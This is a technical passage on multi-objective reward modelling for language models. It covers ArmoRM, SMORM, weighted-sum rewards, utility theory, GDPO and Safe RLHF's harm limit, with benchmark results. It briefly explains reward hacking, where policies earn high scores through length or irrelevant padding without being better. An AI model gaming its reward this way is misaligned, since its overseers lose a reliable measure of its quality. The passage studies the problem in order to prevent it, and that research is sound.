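Comparisons lack an absolute level partly because annotators nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tried comparing responses to different prompts on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, using a reward model in place of annotators. The models trained on these comparisons were more accurate, and the gain was large where responses to the same prompt were very similar.

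Two responses can both deserve a rating of 3 even when one is slightly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA released data from the HelpSteer2 annotators, who had also said which response in each pair they preferred and by how much. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

Some of that 45.5% is probably due to chance. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, and three people picking at random will all choose the same side a quarter of the time. The researchers also filtered out dissenting annotations, as they had for the ratings, which makes chance agreement even more likely.

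Their training results are better evidence that the two formats complement each other. They trained models on the same prompts and responses and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, where guessing scores 50%. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, slightly more than one trained on all five attributes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model, trained on comparisons, scored 91.5. Multiplying its loss by the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") raised that to 92.7, close to the score of the model trained on helpfulness ratings. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7. So the format seems to matter less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

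### ArmoRM: nineteen outputs and weights that depend on the prompt

A weighted sum with fixed weights suits varied prompts poorly, because safety should count for a lot in a question about extreme dieting and for very little in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which sets the weights separately for each prompt. Its developers, a different group from HelpSteer's, also wanted people to see why a response scored well, for example because of its helpfulness or its length.

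No dataset rated all the attributes ArmoRM's developers wanted, so they merged eight, for a total of about 585,000 examples and 19 attributes. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. Each example has ratings only for its own dataset's attributes, and the loss skips the others, so a HelpSteer response contributes only five squared errors. The developers kept attributes with similar names separate because the rating instructions differed, so ArmoRM has one output for HelpSteer's human ratings of helpfulness and another for GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness in UltraFeedback. About three quarters of the examples come from UltraFeedback and Prometheus, two datasets rated mainly by GPT models, so ArmoRM learned its attributes mostly from AI labels.

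The developers froze FsfairX, an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted only the final linear layer, using ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The 19 outputs can therefore use only information that training on overall preferences had left in the representation.

Next comes the correction for length. Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so any sum with positive weights would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each attribute score:

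$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The developers chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses. If $\lambda$ for helpfulness were 0.6, a long answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity would drop to 0.26, while a short one with 0.7 and 0.3 would drop to 0.52 and rank higher. Longer answers are sometimes more helpful because they contain more of what the user needs, and the correction removes that advantage too. The correlation may also return on responses unlike UltraFeedback's.

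Finally, a small *gating network* takes the representation of the prompt and returns 19 weights $g_k(x)$, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y).$$

In an invented example with two attributes, the near-fasting plan has corrected scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the slower plan has 0.6 and 0.8. If the gate gives the diet question weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, the slower plan gets the higher overall score, 0.74 to 0.34. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which might suit the question about poaching an egg, the near-fasting plan would score higher, 0.82 to 0.62. The gate's input is the prompt alone, so the same weights always apply to both responses.

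The developers trained the gate by freezing everything else and applying the Bradley-Terry loss to $R$ on about a million comparisons from ten datasets. The gate learns its priorities, such as giving safety more weight for dieting than for eggs, from overall preferences, so they reflect whatever the annotators of those datasets happened to favour. A developer therefore no longer sets the trade-off explicitly, but can still see the weights afterwards.

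In 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model more than forty times its size. These scores don't separate the effect of the attributes from that of the million pairwise comparisons used to train ArmoRM's gating network.

### Training both kinds of output together

ArmoRM adds attributes to a finished network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train the network on both kinds of data at once. Their starting point is that comparisons are plentiful and good attribute ratings are scarce. Their method, SMORM, puts an overall-preference output $r_0$ and a set of attribute outputs on the same network and adds the two losses:

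$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_0(x,y_w) - r_0(x,y_l)\big) + \sum_{k}\big(\hat r_k(x',y') - a_k(x',y')\big)^2.$$

With a preference gap of 0.5 and the attribute errors from the earlier example, the loss is 0.47 + 0.86 = 1.33. The comparison and the rated response can come from different datasets, so the second term has its own prompt $x'$ and response $y'$.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratings help the overall output resist *reward hacking*, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. A model trained only on comparisons may learn that longer answers tend to win, and so reward length. If the same network also has to predict verbosity and correctness separately, its representation has to distinguish them. The large set of comparisons, in turn, trains the network to tell good responses from bad, so the attribute outputs need fewer ratings.

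They support this with two theorems. The first gives a lower bound on the average attribute score that rises with the overall score: $\bar r \ge c\,r_0 - \varepsilon$. According to the second, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of output, given enough data, because each task adds information about the network's shared parameters. Both theorems assume that the attributes, taken together, rise with overall preference. That is reasonable for HelpSteer2 but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the main experiments used no harmlessness ratings. The first theorem is also limited because $\varepsilon$ may be large enough to make the bound useless, and because the bound applies to predicted attributes, which may be wrong.

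The largest gains came from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained jointly on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings. The average of its attribute outputs scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 when the model was trained on the ratings alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and is unaffected by style, the score rose from 52.0 to 64.4. The ratings-only model was not trained on the 40,000 comparisons, so these figures don't separate the benefit of the method from that of the extra data.

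Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by deriving the comparisons from the HelpSteer2 ratings themselves, so joint training used no extra annotations. The RewardBench score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 51.3 to 56.8. This supports the method, but the starting score was barely better than guessing and the resulting reward model is still weak.

SMORM's overall-preference output improved too. The researchers used it to train policies by PPO without the usual KL penalty, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting responses to those from policies trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model 75.7% of the time on 500 prompts. In a related experiment, a policy trained against the ordinary model became wordier and more complex but less helpful, correct and coherent. With SMORM, all five ratings rose. However, the ratings came from SMORM's own attribute outputs,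 so they favour the policy trained with the same network.

### How the benchmark scores have aged

The RewardBench figures above are dated. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on the benchmark, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called it no longer relevant for testing them. Another reason was that GPT-4 had decided the correct answers to some of the hardest questions, which favoured models trained on GPT-4's judgements. NVIDIA's best model of October 2024 was within about two points of a leading rival on hard questions labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4.

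*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the change in format. Most questions now have one good response and three bad ones, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. JudgeBench, another harder test, still uses pairs.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues report how ArmoRM and some other models with about 8 billion parameters do on the newer tests:

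| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, the network inside ArmoRM | 62.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| Their diffusion model, on ArmoRM's ratings | 65.6 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 76.9 |

ArmoRM led FsfairX by more than five points in 2024 but now trails it by two. It is still ahead on RewardBench 2 but close to chance on JudgeBench. A policy trained against ArmoRM also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, than one trained against FsfairX (71.5 versus 73.6). The attribute outputs and the gate may have suited the old benchmark better than a reward model's actual job. The diffusion model's higher average shows that the ratings weren't the whole problem, although a version trained only on comparisons did almost as well,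 at 65.8.

### What an attribute output has learned

None of these benchmarks tests whether a reward model's "correctness" output measures correctness. Correctness and helpfulness ratings are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 that this output could mostly reflect helpfulness with little increase in squared error.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which tests reward models on harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers use *probing*, which means they freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier to predict a response's label on one attribute from the model's representation of that response. If the classifier does well on new responses, the representation contains information about that attribute. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the others from HelpSteer. MRMBench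 has an easy version with two labels per attribute and a hard version with three.

No model came near the top on all six attributes. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data underrepresent some attributes, or that current training methods do not balance the attributes well.

MRMBench's probes use a model's internal representation, not its attribute outputs, so the benchmark can't show whether ArmoRM's 19 outputs learned anything. ArmoRM and FsfairX get identical scores on all six parts of the hard version, from 81.4% for harmlessness to 44.9% for correctness, as one would expect if they share a frozen network.

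The easy scores also need a lower limit to compare them with. Eurus-RM-7B and RM-Gemma-2B are very different on harmlessness (82.2% and 54.5%), yet both score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity. The likeliest explanation is that their classifiers give the commonest label every time, since 87% of the training examples for complexity have the same one. RM-Gemma-2B may be doing this on nearly every attribute, and it still averages 74.4%. ArmoRM averages 76.6% and the best model 80.6%. ArmoRM's probes are clearly above this apparent floor only for harmlessness. (They could still be picking up something about the other attributes, because a classifier that tries to spot the rarer label may lose accuracy overall.)

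Huo and colleagues find that a reward model's MRMBench score predicts how well a policy trained with it performs. They trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. MRMBench scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the policies' win rates, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. The ten models differed only in the amount of preference data and in which of two Llama networks they started from, so any measure that improves with more data or a better network would correlate with the win rate.

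A more direct test would resemble the eczema example that HelpSteer2's annotators saw. Someone could make one sentence in a good answer false without changing its length or style, then check whether the correctness score falls while the coherence and verbosity scores stay the same.

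## Combining attribute rewards with fixed weights

A developer who scores each attribute separately still needs a single number to train on. This is usually a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights fixed in advance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still describes such sums as "by far the most popular" way to combine objectives. Wu and colleagues tested one on a language model in 2023, and how they calculated the reward explains much of what the model learned to do.

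### Three reward models, one sum

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers first trained T5-large, a small language model, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the faults in its answers to about 2,800 other questions, and the researchers trained one reward model for each type of fault. The relevance model gives +1 to each sub-sentence it classifies as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 to the others. The factuality model likewise gives each sentence +1 or −1. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score with no upper or lower limit, because it was trained on comparisons.

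A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The reward for token $a_t$, written after the text $s_t$, is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. Most tokens therefore receive only the KL penalty, while the last token of a sentence also receives that sentence's scores. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, which explains the +0.3 and −0.5 in the boiling-water example.

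For comparison, the same annotators gave overall preferences between pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to train a second policy in the ordinary way. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the three-reward policy better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in the rest. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large (61 wins to 49) about 29% of the time. The evidence for the three-reward policy is stronger on individual attributes. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and annotators also found fewer errors of the other two types.

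The ordinary policy was a weak baseline because its reward model agreed with annotators on only 57.2% of pairs. The experiment also introduced separate attributes and fault locations at the same time. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment had shown that locating faults helps by itself, so we can't tell from the question-answering results how much the separate attributes contributed.

Separate scores made the policy adjustable. Wu and colleagues retrained it with different weights on relevance, keeping the other two weights fixed. In this table, relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the reward models classified as error-free, factuality is the same share for sentences, and completeness is an average score.

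| Setting | Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Answers in the long setting were 46% longer than in the short one, a large effect for a small change in one weight. This may be because the reward formula favors true but irrelevant padding in the long setting. If the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences, it gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice, for a total of −0.3 in the short setting, −0.1 in the medium and +0.1 in the long.

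The researchers also removed one reward model at a time. These scores come from the development set, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| All but relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| All but factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
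| All but completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When the factuality model was removed instead, the policy gave short answers that didn't use the passages and contained made-up claims. Removing the completeness model had the smallest effect, probably because the factuality reward already encouraged the policy to draw on the passages.

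Surprisingly, factuality fell when the policy copied more. One possible reason is that the reward adds up sentence scores instead of averaging them. An answer with eight true sentences and two false ones scores 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3, while an answer with four sentences, all true, scores only 2. Without a relevance model to discourage length, the longer, less accurate answer gets the higher reward.

### What the weights have to mean

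In Wu and colleagues' sum, relevance and completeness both have a weight of 0.3, but they don't have equal influence. The completeness weight applies once per answer, while the relevance weight applies to every sub-sentence, so the relevance total for an answer with ten sub-sentences can range from −3 to +3. Weights in a sum can be compared directly only when the scores are on comparable scales.

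The same problem is harder to see in Bradley-Terry scores, where the gap between two answers grows with agreement among annotators. If 90% of annotators agree on which of two answers is more harmless and 60% agree on which is more helpful, equal weights give harmlessness more than five times as much influence as helpfulness.

Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, deals with scales explicitly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out at length in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a short version. Each attribute $x_i$ first gets its own utility function $u_i$, which runs from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The additive form is then

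$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\, u_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i = 1.$$

In this form, $k_i$ is the value of moving attribute $i$ from its worst level to its best. Calling harmlessness "twice as important" as helpfulness is meaningless unless we also state the range of each.

The functions $u_i$ also remove a second assumption, that the exchange rate between attributes is constant. On the 0-to-3 scales of the diet example, a developer might give up a point of harmlessness for a point of helpfulness when harmlessness falls from 3 to 2, but refuse the same trade when it falls from 1 to 0. Accepting the first trade requires a higher weight on helpfulness, and refusing the second requires a higher weight on harmlessness, so no weighted sum of the raw scores allows both. A curved $u_i$ can allow both, for example by mapping harmlessness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.7, 0.9 and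 1.

The third assumption is that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another, and no curve can correct for this when it's false. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog, and two answers both comply, one vaguely and one precisely. The precise answer is more helpful as the annotators define it, which makes it worse. But if the harmlessness label only records that both answers are unsafe, any positive weight on helpfulness gives the precise answer the higher total reward. A graded harmlessness score could offset this by marking the precise answer lower, but the developer would then be relying on the harm annotators to correct for helpfulness, which their instructions tell them to ignore.

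Keeney states the conditions exactly. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if a person's preferences among gambles on the first don't change with the level of the second. If this holds in both directions for two attributes, the utility function must have the form

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + k\,k_1 k_2\, u_1 u_2.$$

The last term makes the value of one attribute grow or shrink with the other, but it can't reverse a preference, so even this form doesn't fit the poisoning example. With three or more attributes, Keeney's theorem also requires that trade-offs between certain pairs don't depend on the rest. For example, how much extra length a reader accepts for more detail must not depend on whether the answer is correct.

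The last term disappears only under a stricter condition, which can be tested by asking a person to choose between two coin tosses. One toss gives either a helpful, harmless answer or a useless, dangerous one. The other gives either a helpful, dangerous answer or a harmless refusal. Someone whose preferences fit the additive form is indifferent between the two tosses, so a person who prefers one of them needs a different rule.

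Decision analysts ask such questions of the person whose preferences they want to model. Keeney asked the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before writing a formula, he checked that her attitude to blood shortages didn't depend on how much blood expired unused, and that her attitude to expired blood didn't depend on how large the shortages were. A developer could run a similar check by asking annotators for overall preferences between responses whose attribute scores are already known.

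When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it multiplied attribute scores instead of adding them. The reward on safety-related prompts was helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A response with a safety score of 0 therefore got a reward of 0, however helpful it was. Dividing each diet score by 3 and multiplying the results gives 0.33 for the warning, 0 for the near-fasting plan, 0.44 for the slower plan and 0 for the bare refusal.

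The refusal scores 0, the same as the dangerous plan, so the definition of helpfulness matters. OpenAI's helpfulness score also counts safe alternatives and well-explained refusals, so a good refusal can still earn a high reward. The product only partly solves the poisoning problem, because it stops rewarding precision when safety is exactly 0, but at 0.2 a more helpful answer still earns more. Yuan and colleagues found that, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, the new training made models safer than one trained to refuse, but they didn't compare the product with a weighted sum.

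### A balanced policy that no weights select

Suppose a chatbot can follow one of three policies, with average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The first always gives full but dangerous help, the second always refuses, and the third gives cautious, partial help. If the weight on helpfulness is $w$ and the weight on harmlessness is $1 - w$, the totals are $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest total, even though neither of the others scores higher on both attributes.

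Roijers and colleagues illustrate this standard objection to weighted sums with a mining company that has clients for two minerals. The company can mine a lot of one, a lot of the other, or a smaller amount of both at a third site. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies all its clients, but no pair of prices makes that site the most profitable.

The standard reply is that a policy can be random. Choosing between the first two policies by coin toss gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher on both attributes than the third policy's (0.45, 0.45), so the weighted sum correctly excludes the third policy. More generally, according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can reach every policy on the Pareto front if policies may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026)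 extends the argument to any rule for scoring the averages, as long as raising one attribute's average always raises the score. With $K$ attributes, a mixture of at most $K$ non-random policies is enough to achieve the best score.

Language models already choose their words at random, so the reply applies to them. The KL penalty also spreads probability across the answers. Suppose the three kinds of answer start out equally likely and the weights are equal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each of the extreme answers 38% of the time and the cautious one 23%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it almost never gives the cautious answer.

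But the reply holds only if averages are what matter. Half the people who talk to the coin-tossing chatbot get dangerous advice and the other half get a refusal, so every response fails completely on one attribute. A weighted sum can't distinguish this policy from one that gives everybody an answer scoring 0.5 on both attributes, because it depends only on the averages. For the same reason, Roijers and colleagues consider choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss potentially unethical.

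With a nonlinear rule, the result can depend on whether scores are averaged before or after they are combined. If the rule multiplies the two attributes, averaging first gives the coin-toss policy 0.25, which beats the cautious policy's 0.2025. Multiplying each response's scores first and then averaging gives the coin-toss policy 0, so the cautious policy wins. *AETDICE* (2026) has a similar example with a sum of logarithms, in which a half-and-half mixture scores log 25 when averaging comes first and log 9 when combining comes first, while a balanced action scores log 16 either way. Hayes and colleagues point out that the two orders always agree for a weighted sum, and that combining first is right when a single outcome decides how well someone fares.

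A person who asks a chatbot about dieting usually gets one answer, so the second method seems right for judging harm. It is also easy to use, because RLHF already computes a reward for each response and then averages those rewards. In the three-answer example, replacing the equally weighted sum with the product raises the cautious answer's share at $\beta = 0.1$ from 23% to 79%. Unlike randomising, then, switching to a rule that scores each response as a whole answers the objection.

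### Gradients that conflict

Other researchers keep the weights but try to change how training updates the policy. Training lowers a loss by moving the policy's parameters a small step against the *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When each attribute has its own loss, each also has its own gradient, and these gradients can conflict.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and its loss gradients are (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. With weights of 0.5 each, the combined gradient is (1.5, 0.5). A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 6 but raises the harmlessness loss at a rate of 1. A small step against (1, 2) would lower both losses.

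*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method for finding such steps. RACO applies a DPO loss to each attribute's comparisons, so it needs no reward models. At every step it starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction that helps the attribute that would otherwise improve least. A constant $c$ limits the length of the correction relative to the weighted gradient. In the toy model with $c = 0.8$, the corrected gradient is about (0.6, 1.4), which lowers the two losses at rates of 2.4 and 0.8. Corrections can favour an attribute that the developer gave little weight, so RACO also caps each attribute's share of the correction at its weight.

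Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it does so at a point where no small step improves every attribute. That point is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning the loss's gradient is zero there. Plain training on the weighted loss stops at such points too, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO ends up anywhere better, and any evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

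In one of these, the researchers used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. In 60% of pairs, the annotators had chosen the longer summary. The researchers trained models from the Qwen and Llama families with each of five weightings of quality and conciseness. They then measured, on 2,000 held-out pairs, how strongly each model favoured the better summary and how strongly it favoured the more concise one. RACO achieved the best trade-offs on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the Llama model's quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness.

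The results on helpfulness and harmlessness were less consistent. GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those from two other methods, and RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests at most 166 comparisons for each. If so, any win rate between about 42% and 58% could be due to chance. That range includes all of RACO's reported losses and several of its wins.

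Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) compute the weights from the gradients in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*. Their method divides each attribute's gradient by its current loss, then chooses the weights that make the mixture of these rescaled gradients as short as possible. An attribute with a high loss but a shallow gradient gets more weight, since it probably has more room to improve. In a two-parameter test problem where both losses had the same minimum, the method reached it in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights.

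The gain on language models was much smaller. The researchers trained two small models on UltraFeedback's AI labels for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o then compared the models' responses with the highest-rated ones in the dataset. The overall net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 points for a Gemma model and 4.7 for a Qwen model. For Gemma, the method was the only one of five with a statistically significant overall gain over the starting model. But its lead over equal weights was just 0.3 to 0.7 points on each attribute, and the researchers didn't test whether that lead was significant.

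Vári-Kakas and colleagues offer plausible reasons for the small gains. The four attributes often agree, and the strong KL penalty they used ($\beta = 0.5$) pulls all the gradients towards the starting model. The method might produce larger gains with helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO creates a scale problem of its own. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training favours the response. With several attributes, developers usually add up the rewards before applying this formula to the total.

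Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalising them can hide how many rewards a response earned. In an example with two responses and two yes/no rewards, the first response earns nothing. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second response earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response earns both. It then normalises again over the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

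GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all three have the same total and GRPO gives them zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two rewards are exact opposites after normalisation and cancel, although Liu and colleagues say its advantages would be non-zero.

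Normalising also makes the trade-off between attributes depend on which responses are in the group. Suppose one response scores 3.0 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and another scores 2.9 and 3. After normalisation the two differences are the same size, so a tenth of a point of harmlessness counts as much as three points of helpfulness. This may not matter for yes/no rewards, which Liu and colleagues mostly used, but it is a reason for caution with graded rewards.

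They tested GDPO with automatically computed rewards, not human judgements. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% when trained with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

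In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief, at first at the expense of correctness. They then lowered the weight on length to give correctness more influence. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Wu and colleagues' policy had responded strongly to a much smaller change in weight, so researchers evidently have to find the effect of a given weight by trial.

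Changing the rule to give the length reward only to responses with correct answers worked better. The table gives the results on AIME with both weights at 1.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

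With separate rewards, both algorithms made the model less accurate than before training. With the conditional reward, GDPO made it more accurate and still cut most of the overlong responses. The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses. The value of brevity depends on whether the response is correct, and a weighted sum of the two rewards can't express that dependence.

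## Safety limits and adjustable weights

With fixed weights, a developer has to decide before training how much helpfulness a given amount of harmlessness is worth. There are two main ways to avoid this. One is to set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. The other is to train a model, or a set of models, that lets someone choose the weight on each attribute after training.

### A limit on harm

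Safe RLHF takes the first approach. A limit needs a zero point, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues get a zero point from the safe/unsafe labels that their annotators gave alongside the rankings. They train a model to produce a *harm score* $C(x,y)$, which is higher for more harmful responses. (They call it a cost model.) The loss on one pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big).$$

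Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, as if annotators had also compared each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Suppose annotators label the near-fasting plan unsafe and the warning safe, and a half-trained model gives them harm scores of 0.8 and 0.3. The scores are in the right order, so the first term is only 0.47. The plan's score is correctly above zero, which adds 0.37. The warning's score should be below zero, so it adds 0.85, and training pushes it down harder than it pushes the plan's score up.

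Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a harm score of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness score and $d$ is a safety margin. (The usual KL penalty also applies.) They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average harm score then had to be −3 or lower. For a single response, a score of −3 means a predicted 95% chance that an annotator would label it safe.

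To enforce the limit, they use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda$ that sets the price of harm. The policy trains on $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, which is a weighted sum, but $\lambda$ changes as training goes on:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big).$$

A moving average of recent harm scores approximates $\mathbb{E}[C]$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. While the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ rises. When the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more weight. For example, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a moving average two points over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 4%, to 0.52.

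### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each round, they sampled responses from the current model, had annotators judge them, trained new helpfulness and harm models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and added these prompts to the training set.

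After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses. In these comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Those gains don't isolate the effect of the limit, because each round also added new prompts and annotations. Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed weights is a closer test. The researchers trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca. Very low and very high values improved one attribute but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but Safe RLHF still outperformed them.

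This result is surprising because, in theory, a limit on the average can't beat the right fixed weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the objective with a KL penalty. If some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the best policy within the limit is also the best policy for $R - \lambda C$ at one particular $\lambda$. Safe RLHF should therefore reach a policy that a fixed weight could also have produced. The seven values tested may have missed that weight, or changing the weight during training may help a finite run get closer to the best policy. The fixed-weight reward, as Dai and colleagues write it, also isn't divided by $1+\nu$, so a high $\nu$ would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

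The limit still has a practical advantage because training with it finds a weight in one run, and "keep the average harm score below −3" is easier to justify than a value of $\nu$ found by trial and error.

### What an average lets through

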